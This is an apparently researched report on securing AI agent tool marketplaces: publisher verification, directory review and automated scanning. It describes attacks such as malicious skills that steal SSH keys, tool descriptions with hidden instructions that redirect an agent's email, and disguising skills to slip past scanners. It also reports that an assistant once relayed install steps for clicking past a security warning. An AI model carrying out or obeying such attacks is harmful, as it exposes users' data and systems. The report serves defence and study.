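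Public catalogues, including Glama and LobeHub, carried more than 600 listings for the campaign's repositories. Some catalogues automatically copied the attacker's documentation, including its download link, so users' trust in the catalogue extended to the malware.

Users increasingly leave the search for tools to AI assistants, so they are less likely to notice a wrong name. Island asked Gemini and ChatGPT to find a free MCP server for Walmart, and both put the same malicious repository first. Claude Code did somewhat better when asked for a free skill for writing cinematic prompts. In one run it recommended the legitimate repository but also gave the malicious one's installation steps, including an instruction to click past a Windows security warning. In other runs it looked more closely at the malicious repository and refused to recommend it.

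Domains have the same weakness. The security company AIR built a harmless test skill, advertised as a way to make web pages with Google's design tool Stitch. *Fake-Skill umgeht Scanner* reports that the skill sent agents to `stitch-design.ai`, a domain that belonged to AIR and had no connection to Google. AIR could therefore have passed any domain challenge for it. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents. The Hacker News (2026) advises readers to treat that figure sceptically because AIR is its only source and was launching its own skill marketplace.

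Popularity is a poor substitute for a verified name. One FakeGit repository imitated a project with over 67,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) and collected 63 of its own, enough to look established at a glance. AIR got its test skill merged into someone else's repository with about 36,000 stars, and the skill took on that project's reputation within days.

Skill marketplaces are particularly exposed. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* points out that skill names have no namespace, so a malicious skill can take the same name as a legitimate one, and that anyone can call a skill "official". The security company Snyk found that ClawHub, the marketplace hit by the ClawHavoc campaign, required only a week-old GitHub account. An attacker need only wait a week, and FakeGit used about 6,600 accounts. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*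 reports that attackers on another marketplace, skills.sh, cloned existing skills and added harmful code later.

Platforms could go beyond their current checks by having a program compare each new publisher's name with those of well-known publishers and hold close matches for a person to examine. Verified namespaces make this comparison possible because they confirm that the publisher using `com.example` owns `example.com`, but a separate check still has to compare the names.

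### What SafeDep found in the registry

The software security company SafeDep examined the official registry's data and reported in *The State of MCP Registries* that about 64.7 million server entries came from only 1,691 distinct packages. SafeDep attributed the duplication to developers publishing from automated build systems, which add a new entry each time they run, even when the version hasn't changed. It also concluded that typosquatting (registering a slight misspelling of a known name) remains a problem despite the GitHub and domain checks.

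The larger number is hard to believe because it works out to about 38,000 entries per package. SafeDep was writing a few months after the registry opened in September 2025, so every package would have needed a new entry roughly every five minutes. Kraishan's scan of the same registry in August 2026 covered 14,353 servers. SafeDep may have counted the same records many times.

The duplication itself is plausible, though, and it matters to anyone who builds a catalogue from the registry. They can't tell from the number of entries how many publishers there are or how established any of them is. A catalogue should group entries by namespace and underlying package before anyone judges them.

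### Abandoned accounts

A check at submission can't detect whether someone else later takes over the publisher's name. When a GitHub user changes their username, the old one becomes available to others. GitHub redirects visitors from the old repository address to the new one, but the redirect ends if someone registers the old username and creates a repository with the same name. Any marketplace that stored only the old address will then deliver the new owner's files.

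In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) measured how many skills were exposed to this kind of takeover. GitHub permanently retires the names of some popular repositories, so they had to test each case. They registered the abandoned usernames and typed in the old repository names to see whether GitHub would allow them, without creating any repositories. They found seven repositories that an attacker could have taken over, with 121 skills pointing to them. Skills.sh listed 77 of these skills, and another marketplace, SkillsDirectory, listed 44.

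Most of the skills had few users. The median for those on skills.sh was 25 downloads, although one had 2,032. The count of skills is also a minimum, because the researchers had to register GitHub accounts by hand and so tried only repositories with at least five stars. They kept the usernames so that nobody else could take them.

The marketplaces' own publisher checks made little difference here. SkillsDirectory required a GitHub login, while skills.sh required no login and added any skill that someone installed with its command-line program. Both were vulnerable because their programs fetched the files from GitHub at installation. ClawHub was less exposed because it distributed its own copy of each skill, and Holzbauer and colleagues recommended that the others do the same. Hosting copies prevents the new owner of a recycled username from silently replacing the files, though it may not stop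 them from logging in with that username and publishing an "update".

The official MCP registry's names carry a similar risk. A GitHub login grants the namespace that matches the current username, so under that rule a stranger who registers `alice` after its original owner gives it up could publish as `io.github.alice`. Similarly, someone who buys a lapsed domain can post a new public key and claim its namespace. Repeating these checks every month wouldn't help, because the new owner would pass them.

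### SkillJacking

AIR has reported takeovers on a much larger scale in research it calls SkillJacking. It found 925 skills in active use that had been hijacked from their original maintainers, and these reached 134,000 agents, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*. The article is mainly about Plugin4Shell, a flaw that lets changed code get past a version pin.

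The first figure counts skills, and a single repository can hold many. Holzbauer and colleagues' 121 skills came from only seven repositories, so 925 skills could mean far fewer than 925 takeovers. The article doesn't explain how AIR counted agents, or whether "reached" means that an agent had installed a skill or had run one after the takeover. It also doesn't say whether criminals hijacked the skills or AIR did so as a demonstration. AIR sells a product meant to stop such attacks. The number is best read as a sign that takeovers are practical, which Holzbauer and colleagues' smaller but better documented study supports.

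Which check would have noticed depends on how the skills changed hands:

- If someone registered an abandoned username, a platform could have caught it by storing GitHub's numeric account ID, which stays with the original account when the username changes. The newcomer's ID would not have matched.
- If someone stole the maintainer's login, the ID would have matched and a fresh login would have succeeded. A signature could have exposed the intruder, provided that the maintainer kept the signing key somewhere other than the stolen account.
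- If the maintainer sold or gave away the account, along with any keys, no identity check would have shown anything unusual. Only someone who compared the new files with the old ones could have noticed.

For domains, the publisher's public key serves the same purpose as the numeric ID. A platform that stores the key can treat a new one as a possible change of owner and investigate before accepting another version. Honest publishers also replace their keys, so this will produce false alarms, but probably few enough for a person to handle.

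### Legitimate resellers

A small company might sell a connector to accounting software made by a larger company, with a contract and permission to use the larger company's interface. The small company can publish under its own domain in the MCP registry and pass the domain challenge for its own server in OpenAI's directory. OpenAI would display the small company's verified name, which is accurate.

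To a platform, however, the reseller looks much like an impostor. Both offer a tool for the accounting software from a domain that the software's maker doesn't own. A rule that only the maker may publish such a tool would stop the impostor, but would also remove the reseller and many useful community tools. The same ambiguity helped the malicious Walmart server, since it is normal for an outside developer to write a tool for a well-known shop.

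Anthropic's rule at least applies the right test here, because it allows a reseller that legitimately proxies the service. Someone then has to establish that the reseller has an arrangement with the software maker. A contract would be good evidence, and so would a page on the maker's own site that names the reseller. Proof that the reseller controls its own domain is not evidence of an arrangement.

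### Attested tool-server admission

With all of these checks, the host relies on a registry or directory to have looked at the publisher earlier. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, proposes that the host should check for itself before using a server. The server publishes a short signed document at a fixed address, and the host refuses to treat the server as admitted unless the document passes. An invented example, using the proposal's fields, looks like this:

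```json
{
  "v": 1,
  "id": "com.example.mail",
  "publisher": "Example Corp",
  "version": "2.3.1",
  "clearance": "internal",
  "capabilities": ["mcp-server"],
  "netAllowedHosts": ["mcp.example.com"],
  "signerKeyId": "example-2026",
  "signature": "<signature over the fields above>"
}
```

The `clearance` field gives the most sensitive level of data that the server is cleared to handle. Each host keeps a list of the keys it trusts, called a trust root, which also records the levels that each key may vouch for. The host makes its checks in order and stops at the first failure:

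1. The document is well formed and describes an MCP server.
2. It has a signature and identifies the key that made it.
3. That key is in the trust root.
4. The key has not expired.
5. The host allows that key to vouch for the stated level.
6. The signature matches the document's contents.
7. The level is high enough for the data involved.
8. If the document lists hosts, the server's address is among them.

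Only the sixth check is cryptographic. It proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these fields, so raising the clearance level afterwards would invalidate the signature. The other checks compare the document with the host's settings and the server's address. The host also keeps a separate list of the tools it will call on each server, so admitting a server doesn't give the agent access to every tool it offers.

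Metere works for Enclawed, which makes the software, and tested it himself. Two valid documents passed and twelve invalid ones failed, each at the expected check. This testing exposed a weakness in an earlier version that let an attacker reuse a valid document on a different host. A language model then wrote 14,378 distinct forged documents, and the software rejected all of them. This is limited evidence of security, because the model never had a trusted private key and so could not have produced a valid signature in any number of attempts.

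Metere also tested the software with Google's live Gmail server. Google publishes no such document, so the software relied on Enclawed's own signed file to approve the connection. The test showed that the list of permitted tools worked, but it didn't involve a document from an independent publisher.

The design leaves abandoned domains open to misuse because the signed document is public and the server never has to prove that it holds the private key. Someone who buys a lapsed domain could serve a saved copy of the old owner's document from the old address, and it would pass every check until the signing key expired or the host stopped trusting it. The proposal also permits documents that list no hosts, and an attacker could serve a copy of one from any address unless the host has another way to authenticate the server. Metere leaves expiry dates for individual documents and a way to revoke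 compromised keys to future work. The proposal does not try to detect an admitted server that misbehaves through the tools it is allowed to offer.

Metere gives no figures for what this would cost a small developer. Creating a key, signing a short file and posting it should cost almost nothing. Getting hosts to trust the key is likely to be harder, since each host decides for itself which keys to accept. A large company can probably negotiate that with every major host, but a developer working alone may not get a reply. A host in strict mode would then refuse the developer's server, however well it was written.

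Metere argues that a common standard would let developers publish one document instead of a different one for each host. That would save work on the format, but hosts would still have to agree on whom to trust. A directory could sign documents for small developers it had already checked, so that they would not have to approach each host separately. Hosts would then be relying on the quality of the directory's review.

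## Reviewing a tool before it is listed

Someone has to examine a tool to find out whether it works as described and handles users' data properly, because knowing who published it isn't enough. Platforms differ widely in how closely they do this. The table compares three of them, using a plugin with an MCP server as the example for OpenAI.

| | Official MCP registry | Anthropic's directory | OpenAI's directory |
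| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the developer supplies | A name, a description and a pointer to the code or server | A server address, listing details and seven policy acknowledgments | A plugin package, a test account, eight test cases, a video and policy attestations |
| Automated checks before listing | Control of the name, and the length and format of the text | Compliance with the directory's policy | Metadata, skills and tool definitions |
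| Who tries the tools | Nobody has to | The developer, plus Anthropic's reviewers for a Verified listing | The developer, then OpenAI's review team |
| Grounds for refusal or removal | Illegal content, malware, spam, or a server that doesn't work | A breach of the directory policy | A breach of the plugin guidelines |

The Model Context Protocol registry's maintainers have a policy of leaving up servers that are buggy, duplicate others, or have security vulnerabilities. They tell anyone who uses the registry's data to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". A server with a flaw that lets strangers run commands through it can therefore stay in the registry even after someone reports the flaw.

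Anthropic takes submissions through a web portal. According to the company, the portal connects to the submitted server, reads its tool list and flags any tool that lacks a title or a label marking it as read or write. The developer then declares whether the service behind the tools is their own, a partner's or a third party's, confirms that they have run every tool, and accepts seven policy statements. Anthropic scans the submission automatically and, by default, lists it as a Community connector. A person reviews some submissions, but many developers may never hear from a reviewer.

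A Verified listing involves more work. Reviewers ask for test access by email and run a functional test of each tool. Developers can't apply for Verified status. According to Anthropic, an automatic process picks out listings that seem highly useful to Claude users. Choosing by usefulness makes sense for a label meant to signal quality, but it is a poor way to find dangerous tools, because a little-used connector that can delete files may never get a functional test.

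In OpenAI's process, more of the work happens before listing. OpenAI runs automated checks on the uploaded package and the connected server. The developer must fix setup errors but can refer some other findings to the review team. The team also gets a video of the plugin in use and a test account with sample data. The account must work without a second login step.

The developer writes five positive test cases and three negative ones. Each positive case gives a prompt, the tools that should run and the expected result. The negative cases are requests that the plugin should not carry out. OpenAI's sample submission is for a note-taking plugin, and its positive cases include finding notes about a product launch and reporting that a search has no matches. In the negative cases, the user asks the plugin to transfer $100, delete all notes or open a workspace that the account can't access. If the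 team rejects a plugin, it emails the developer the reason, and the developer can appeal by replying.

OpenAI does not require test cases or a video for plugins that contain only skills, but it scans them automatically and they must still meet the listing rules. This exemption is a notable gap because the ClawHavoc campaign consisted of skills.

### What the rules forbid

Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules overlap heavily. The rules that matter for security cover what a tool's text may contain, what data the tool may request and what it may do.

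Both companies require a tool's description to match its behaviour. This mainly protects users from an agent's honest mistakes, because the model chooses tools by their descriptions. If a tool described as "tidies the mailbox" deletes old messages, an agent will eventually use it to delete something its user wanted to keep. A reviewer can run the tool and compare the result with the description, but only for effects that are visible from outside. This test would miss a mail search tool that also copies each query to another company, because the search results would be the same.

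The rule against hidden instructions addresses tool poisoning. Anthropic's directory policy prohibits hidden, obfuscated or encoded instructions. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* prohibit text that seeks secrets, directs unauthorised transfers of data or conceals behaviour. Invariant Labs' calculator would have broken several of these rules. But its description was in plain English, so a reviewer who looked only for encoded text would have missed it. Anthropic's checklist for developers covers such cases because it also rules out descriptions that tell Claude to behave in ways unrelated to the tool's function.

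Anthropic's policy separately forbids a tool from making Claude call other software, or interfering with such calls, unless the user wants that. The calculator redirected a user's email through this kind of interference. OpenAI's guidelines also forbid a plugin from telling the model to prefer it over competitors. This rule protects fair competition as well as users, and a reviewer can check for violations by reading the plugin's text.

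Anthropic also prohibits descriptions that direct Claude to fetch behavioural instructions from outside sources. Otherwise, a developer could get approval for a harmless description that points to a harmless web page, then rewrite the page. AIR's test skill relied on a similar arrangement. OpenAI's nearest equivalent rule forbids a general-purpose tool that looks up and runs operations the reviewers never saw.

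Even when a developer follows these rules, reviewers can't see everything the model will read before the tool is published. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) analysed the code of ChatGPT apps, the predecessors of today's plugins, and found that some apps compose messages to the model while running, often from content that the developer's server returns.

The rules on data collection address both careless developers and thieves. Anthropic lets a tool collect only the data it needs for its function, and prohibits collecting extra conversation data even for logs. It also bars tools from querying Claude's memory, chat history or the user's files. OpenAI prohibits "just in case" fields, requests for chat transcripts, and the collection of passwords, payment card data, health information and government identity numbers. It also advises against asking for a city, because ChatGPT can supply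 a rough location. A reviewer can check a tool's schema against these limits, but can't check what a remote server does with the data afterwards.

Finally, neither directory normally accepts tools that transfer money, although Anthropic can give written permission. OpenAI does allow plugins to sell physical goods if the customer pays on the seller's own site. The ban limits the damage whatever the cause, including when an agent picks the wrong recipient. Reviewers can apply it without judging anyone's intentions, but it also excludes money-transfer tools from honest banks.

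### A submission that fails and comes back

Suppose an invented company called Pinewall makes software for shared task lists. Its developer wants to connect it to AI agents and submits a server with a single tool:

```json
{
  "name": "api_request",
  "description": "Makes a request to the API.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "method": { "enum": ["GET", "POST", "PATCH", "DELETE"] },
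      "path": { "type": "string" },
      "body": { "type": "object" },
      "conversation": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Recent messages, for context"
      }
    },
    "required": ["method", "path"]
  }
}
```

In this interface, `GET` reads data, `POST` creates it, `PATCH` changes it and `DELETE` removes it. The design is convenient for Pinewall because one tool covers every current and future feature.

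Anthropic rejects the tool because its checklist doesn't allow one tool to accept both safe and unsafe methods, even if the description explains the difference. The description also fails because it doesn't name the interface that the tool calls. The `conversation` field collects messages the tool doesn't need, and the tool has no title or label showing whether it reads or writes. In an April 2026 FAQ, Anthropic reported that missing labels caused 30% of rejections.

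No label would work well for this tool, because Claude uses the labels to decide which calls need the user's confirmation. If Pinewall marked the tool as read-only, Claude could delete tasks without asking. If Pinewall marked it as destructive, Claude would ask before every search.

The developer's first idea is to split the tool in two, with `api_read` for `GET` and `api_write` for everything else, both still accepting any path. With proper labels and a link to Pinewall's documentation, this might meet Anthropic's minimum, although Anthropic prefers separate tools for creating, updating and deleting. OpenAI would probably still reject it, because its guidelines require a separate tool for each operation that the model can call. The developer therefore drops the `conversation` field and splits the tool further:

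| Tool | Inputs | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `search_tasks` | Search words | Reads only |
| `create_task` | List, title, due date | Adds a task |
| `update_task` | Task ID, changed fields | Can overwrite information |
| `delete_task` | One task ID | Deletes a task |

For OpenAI, Pinewall also prepares a test account with a sample list. In the positive test cases, the plugin is asked to search for launch tasks, add a task, change a due date, delete one named task and run a search that has no matches. In the negative cases, it is asked to pay an invoice mentioned in a task, delete an entire list and open another customer's list. The request to delete a list is the most informative of these because no tool does it in one step, but an agent could call `delete_task` forty times. The developer has to state what the agent should do instead, such as asking the user a question.

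The new version passes review. A reviewer has probably tried the prompts if it is listed in OpenAI's directory. Anthropic's directory lists the connector with a Community label, perhaps without anyone at Anthropic having run any of its tools.

The split helps because a user can now allow searches and refuse deletions, but Pinewall's server still has the same access to the user's account as before. If `search_tasks` secretly sent each query to an advertising company, it would break the rules and still pass all eight test cases. A dishonest developer also knows which account the reviewers will use and which prompts they are likely to try, so the developer could make the server follow the rules only for that account.

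### What approval means to users

Anthropic has changed how its documentation defines the Verified label. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Connector verification* described verified connectors as reviewed for "quality and security". A July version of its *Connectors directory* listed security, reliability and compatibility. By October, Anthropic had added that verification "isn't a security audit". In November, Anthropic explained that the label means it tested the connector's tools for quality and compatibility, and that the connector met the directory policy at the time of review. It added that the developer can change the tools afterwards.

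It isn't clear whether the review changed or only the wording. Either way, someone who connected a Verified connector in June had good reason to think Anthropic had checked its security. The newer wording is more accurate, but users have to open the documentation to see it, and the checkmark itself looks the same. Community connectors come with a more direct warning. Before a user connects one, Claude shows a reminder that Anthropic hasn't reviewed it in depth.

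There is little direct evidence of how users read these labels, but some developers present a listing as more than it is. Tallyfy's *How to list your MCP server in Claude Connectors Directory* says that acceptance into the directory is itself the "verified by Anthropic" status. This is wrong under the current rules, because accepted connectors normally receive a Community label. *Origin Is Now Available in the Anthropic Connectors Directory* (Thompson, 2026), which announced the company Origin's listing, called the directory a "curated, vetted catalog", although by then it also held Community connectors. Both companies benefit from a generous reading of their listings, so these examples show what customers are likely to hear but not whether they believe it.

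The best evidence about users' beliefs comes from voice assistants. In *Dangerous Skills Got Certified*, Cheng, Wilson and colleagues (2020) surveyed 203 American users of Amazon Alexa and Google Assistant. Some 71% of Alexa users and 90% of Google users said they "definitely" or "probably" trusted the company to detect inappropriate content in outside developers' apps. More than 90% in both groups expected the company to reject malicious apps before publishing them. About 42% of the Alexa users enabled new apps by voice, without seeing the store page where a label or warning might appear.

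The survey is old and was about inappropriate content, so it can't establish how people interpret a checkmark in Claude. But it suggests that users assume a company has checked everything in its store, with or without a badge. A platform that doesn't do security audits should probably say so next to the badge.

### Earlier stores: Alexa, Google Assistant and ChatGPT plugins

Amazon and Google also reviewed outside developers' apps for their voice assistants (Amazon called them skills, though they were unlike the skills that agents load today). Between April 2019 and July 2020, Cheng and colleagues tested these reviews by submitting apps that deliberately broke the rules, 234 to Amazon and 381 to Google. The violations included advertising to children, collecting personal information without a privacy policy, and making false medical claims.

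Amazon eventually approved all 234, 193 of them on the first attempt. For the other 41, the researchers added a counter that held back the offending response until, for example, the sixth time someone opened the app. Of these, 38 passed on the second attempt and the other three later. Google approved 148 (39%), even though the researchers used the same trick there.

The study identified several reasons for Amazon's poor result:

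- Testers usually tried fewer than three responses, so they never reached the hidden content. Some apps passed even though the first response broke a rule.
- Amazon relied heavily on a form in which developers declared what their app did. One children's app asked for a full name, and the testers supplied one. They approved the app anyway, apparently because the form denied that it collected personal data.
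- Decisions were inconsistent. Amazon rejected one app with hate speech twice, for different reasons, and then approved it with the same content.
- Nobody seemed to notice patterns. The researchers submitted 20 apps from one account within ten minutes, each breaking a different rule, and Amazon approved them all the same day.

The experiment mostly tested rules about content, and the researchers didn't try to steal anything. But Amazon's testers approved a children's app that asks for a full name, which suggests that they would have missed subtler problems too. Amazon told the researchers that it had added further checks. *SkillDetective* (Young, Liao and colleagues, 2022) later tested 54,055 published Alexa apps automatically and found that 6,079 (11%) broke at least one policy, as did 175 of 5,583 Google apps (3%).

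Even a thorough review would not have caught changes made after approval. For *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues (2021) published a trip planner that Amazon had approved, then changed the code on their own server so that the app asked users for a phone number. Amazon's rules allowed this kind of change without a new review. To prepare for it, the researchers had registered a type of reply before certification that could hold a phone number but that the app never used during the tests.

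They also found a way around Amazon's permission system. Apps needed permission to get a phone number from the user's account, but Amazon approved one of their apps that asked the user for the number aloud. Amazon told Threatpost that it reviewed security during certification and continually monitored live apps.

*When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On* (2022) argues that the design of these platforms made certification seem almost impossible. An app's code ran on its developer's server, so reviewers could only talk to the app and observe its responses.

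OpenAI's first plugins for ChatGPT, launched in 2023, had the same design. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) examined 268 of them and found many that could harm users, though perhaps often through bugs or poor design. OpenAI already had sensible rules, such as requiring confirmation before a plugin altered a user's data. But the researchers called OpenAI's review process "frail", and cited online reports and some developers' experience as signs that it didn't fully enforce those rules. This is weaker evidence than the Alexa experiment, because the researchers didn't submit bad plugins to test the review.

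### Which weaknesses remain

The biggest weakness is still hidden code. Anthropic and OpenAI cannot see the code on a remote MCP server, just as Amazon could not see an Alexa app's code, and the developer can still change the server's code at any time. OpenAI now rescans tool definitions every day, which should detect a new phone-number field but not a new use for data the tool already receives.

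Both companies still rely on developers' declarations. In Anthropic's portal, developers themselves report whether they have permission to use a service, whether the connector handles health data and whether they tested the tools. A false answer could easily get through for a Community listing, as happened at Amazon.

OpenAI's eight test cases probably cover more of a plugin than the one or two responses that Amazon's testers usually tried. But a counter like the one Cheng and colleagues used would evade them just as easily, by delaying the bad behaviour until after the review. Longer tests with unannounced prompts and fresh accounts would make this evasion harder.

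The companies have improved how they examine a tool's definitions. Anthropic and OpenAI automatically read every tool's name and description, and OpenAI insists on seeing each operation separately. Amazon had similar information about its apps, including the types of reply they could accept, but its testers seem to have ignored it. No one appears to have repeated Cheng and colleagues' experiment on today's directories, so outsiders can't tell how well the new checks work. The companies could arrange such a test and publish the results.

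Today's directories are also much smaller than Amazon's, which had over 100,000 Alexa apps, so careful review is more feasible. Anthropic's *Observability for developers building connectors* reported just over 300 third-party connectors in June 2026. Wang, Jha and Lin counted 888 apps in ChatGPT's directory in May 2026, but that was up from 122 in December, with 369 arriving in March alone. If that growth continues, each submission will get less attention unless OpenAI keeps adding reviewers. ClawHub had more than 67,000 skills when Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) collected their data for *ClawHub Security Signals*, too many for any team to test by hand. It now runs automated checks before listing a skill.

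### Open listing or strict review

When it launched the registry, Model Context Protocol (2025) argued that users' needs differ and that marketplaces should select tools for their own users. A company with strict privacy requirements can build a private catalogue from the registry's data, while a hobbyist can accept more risk. A single standard set by the registry's maintainers would be too strict for some users and too lax for others.

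Strict review also gives a host company power over its competitors. OpenAI's guidelines call for plugins to do something its own products don't, and prohibit them from selling subscriptions or other digital goods. Neither rule improves security much. OpenAI also refuses plugins that are mainly unofficial connectors to another company's service. This stops some impostors but excludes useful tools by independent developers.

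Review also causes delays. In April 2026, Anthropic couldn't promise to answer every submission individually. Its automatic Community listings presumably shorten the wait. A developer who fixes a bug or serves a small group of users shouldn't have to wait months for a reviewer.

Refusing to list a tool doesn't necessarily keep it away from users, either. Anthropic lets developers share a link that fills in a server's address as a custom connector, and the user only has to confirm it. It also lets developers list a connector with safe settings and give business customers a separate address with greater permissions. The version with greater permissions gets no directory review, so the customer has to review it.

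The best argument for strict review is that it can work. In the experiment, Google's reviewers stopped 61% of the bad apps, and 76% of those aimed at children, while Amazon's reviewers permanently stopped none. Google's stricter review may have reduced choice. In July 2020 Google had only 114 children's apps, compared with Amazon's 3,401, although Alexa's popularity and Amazon's rewards for prolific developers may explain much of the difference.

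Open listing also works only if someone checks the tools later. The catalogues that copied FakeGit's malicious repositories didn't check them, and most users can't check tools themselves.

How much review a tool needs therefore depends largely on what the platform does with the listing. A registry that only records which tools exist can reasonably accept almost anything, if the people who use its data know that it does. A host that recommends a tool to its users should test it first. Anthropic doesn't yet do this, because Claude can suggest any connector in the directory during a conversation, including Community connectors. Limiting suggestions to Verified connectors would keep the directory open to new developers without having Claude recommend tools that nobody at Anthropic has tried.

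## Scanning and testing tools for malicious behaviour

Large marketplaces receive more tools than people can review. According to *MalSkillBench*, daily submissions on the major skill platforms rose from under 50 to over 500 within weeks. Platforms of that size need automated scanners to examine every submission, so that people review only the doubtful ones.

Evaluating a scanner requires both its detection rate, the share of malicious tools it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless tools it flags. A scanner could achieve a perfect detection rate by flagging every tool, or avoid all false alarms by flagging none.

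### Four ways to examine a tool

Suppose a skill for sorting invoices contains a script that reads the user's private SSH key and sends it to an outside server. A platform could discover this in four ways.

Pattern rules search a tool's files for text or bytes that resemble known attacks, such as the path to an SSH key near an upload command. Antivirus signatures work in much the same way. The rules run quickly, but harmless tools contain many of the same patterns. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, tested 140 skills with public rule collections for YARA, a widely used pattern-matching program. The harmless skills triggered an average of 106 alerts each and the malicious ones 60, so a high number of alerts did not indicate that a skill was dangerous.

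Code analysis follows data through a program without running it. It could connect the line that reads the key with the line that sends it, even if the two are far apart. But it needs the source code, and it can't assess a written instruction in the skill for the agent to send the key.

A language model can read a skill's instructions and code together and judge whether they fit its purpose. For example, a skill that sorts invoices has no obvious need for an SSH key. *MalSkillBench* found that such scanners detect more attacks than pattern rules do, but also flag many legitimate skills that install helper programs, run commands or request access tokens.

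The model may also obey instructions hidden in the text it is checking. According to Tenable's *Introducing the CyberAgents Exchange AI Inspector*, the security company takes precautions in its own registry by passing each submission to the model as clearly marked data and not counting a refusal to analyse it as a clean result.

The fourth way is to have an agent use the skill in a sandbox while other software records the files it opens, the programs it starts and the connections it makes. The record would show the key leaving the machine no matter how the developer had written the script, but it covers only what happened during that run.

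| Method | What it examines | What it tends to miss | What it can do with a remote server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern rules | Text and bytes in the files | New attacks, and harm written as ordinary instructions | Search the tool definitions and results |
| Code analysis | The paths that data can take through a program | Instructions in prose, and code that the tool downloads later | Nothing, without the source code |
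| Language model | Instructions, code and stated purpose together | Manipulation that reads like a normal instruction | Read the tool definitions and results |
| Sandbox run | What the tool does on the test machine | Anything that doesn't happen during the run | Record what the agent sends and receives, but not what the server does with it |

Scanners also detect some kinds of harm better than others. Hu and colleagues tested detectors on malicious tools made in the laboratory. Cisco's scanner for MCP servers missed at most 7% of the standalone tools that sent data to an attacker, abused stolen credentials or downloaded a malicious program, but it missed every tool that encrypted files or planted false records in the agent's memory. It wrongly flagged under 2% of harmless code repositories in every category, while scanners from Tencent and Ant Group wrongly flagged between 22% and 59%, depending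 on the category. Two of the researchers inspected 200 tools that at least one of the six detectors had flagged, and found none that was explicitly malicious.

### Three scanners on one marketplace

ClawHub runs three scanners on each skill, and the results for the whole marketplace are public. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared the three on 67,453 skills, using the latest version of each as of 31 May 2026:

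- VirusTotal checks a skill's files with about 70 antivirus engines and looks up the reputation of any web addresses.
- A static analyser searches the code and text for patterns such as dangerous commands and exposed passwords.
- SkillSpector, which NVIDIA makes, uses rules and a language model to judge whether a skill's instructions and capabilities are risky.

A program called ClawScan then labels each skill clean, suspicious or malicious. It consists mostly of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which receives the three scanners' results, information about the publisher and any moderation history.

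| Scanner | Skills flagged | Of 41,743 "clean" | Of 25,504 "suspicious" | Of 206 "malicious" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VirusTotal | 5,225 (7.7%) | 4.4% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| Static analyser | 4,434 (6.6%) | 3.2% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 (48.7%) | 32.7% | 75.3% | 6.8% |

At least one of the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, or 52.8% of the marketplace. In 81.9% of those cases, only one scanner flagged the skill. All three flagged just 468 skills (0.69% of the marketplace).

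Koc and colleagues also measured the overlap between each pair of scanners by dividing the number of skills that both flagged by the number that either flagged. The highest overlap was 10.4%, between SkillSpector and the static analyser. The overlaps were low partly because the scanners flagged different numbers of skills. SkillSpector flagged six times as many as VirusTotal, so their overlap could have been at most 16% even if SkillSpector had flagged everything that VirusTotal did. Agreement was also low on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.045 to 0.082, so the scanners agreed only slightly more than they would have by flagging skills at random.

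The scanners' results most likely differ because they look for different things. VirusTotal mostly finds known malware in bundled files. SkillSpector mostly finds skills that have a lot of power or don't fully disclose what they do, and many of those are legitimate. One skill that ClawScan rated clean got SkillSpector's top risk score of 100 because the skill copies meeting notes to local files using the access token from the user's desktop session. It does this openly, so the score reflects the risk a user would be accepting and isn't evidence of wrongdoing.

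This makes it hard to turn the scanners' results into a simple rule for blocking skills. If ClawHub blocked every skill that any scanner flagged, it would remove more than half the skills in its marketplace and still admit 50 of the 206 that ClawScan classified as malicious. No scanner flagged those 50, and ClawScan relied on other evidence, such as who had published the skill. If ClawHub instead blocked only the skills that all three scanners flagged, it would stop at most 14 of the 206. Blocking on VirusTotal's result alone would stop 150 of them, but it would also block 5,075 skills that ClawScan classified as clean or only suspicious.

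Koc and colleagues conclude that registries need several kinds of evidence, and human judgement for disputed cases. Their data are good evidence against relying on one scanner. They can't establish which scanner is most accurate, because the verdicts are automated and ClawScan receives the scanners' results before it issues its own. A "malicious" verdict also doesn't always mean malware. One skill received it for openly helping agents get past CAPTCHAs and bot detection.

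### Running a skill and following the data

Scanners that judge a skill by its files are also vulnerable to attackers who change how the files look. For *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology built SkillCloak, a program that disguises malicious skills without changing what they do. Most of the disguised skills passed most of the scanners tested.

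Their second program, SkillDetonate, ignores how a skill looks and works from what happens when an agent uses it:

1. An ordinary coding agent uses the skill inside a sandbox.
2. If the agent or a script opens a sensitive file, such as an SSH key, the sandbox returns a marker like `#data1` in place of the contents.
3. SkillDetonate records what each program asks the operating system to do. Once a program has read marked data, every file it writes afterwards counts as marked too, so encoding or compressing the data doesn't hide where it came from.
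4. If the skill writes new instructions for the agent during the run, the agent receives those as well.
5. SkillDetonate flags the skill if marked data goes to a destination that isn't on an approved list, if the skill writes outside its permitted folders, or if it runs a program from an untrusted source.

The marker also makes it possible to trace data through the agent's own text, which recording system calls can't do and ordinary malware analysis doesn't need to do. Since the agent has seen only `#data1`, any later message that contains that marker must draw on the sensitive file.

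SkillDetonate detected 96.7% of attacks that researchers had injected into skills for a benchmark and 87.3% of real malicious skills, with a false-alarm rate of 2.0%. Tracking where data went mainly helped reduce false alarms. Without it, the false-alarm rate rose to 16%, because a harmless skill that opened a sensitive file or used the network looked the same as one that stole data.

Checking each skill took about two and a half minutes, compared with 21 seconds for Cisco's skill scanner. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* describes this as reasonable for a check that runs once at installation. A marketplace with 500 submissions a day would need about 21 hours of machine time, which is feasible.

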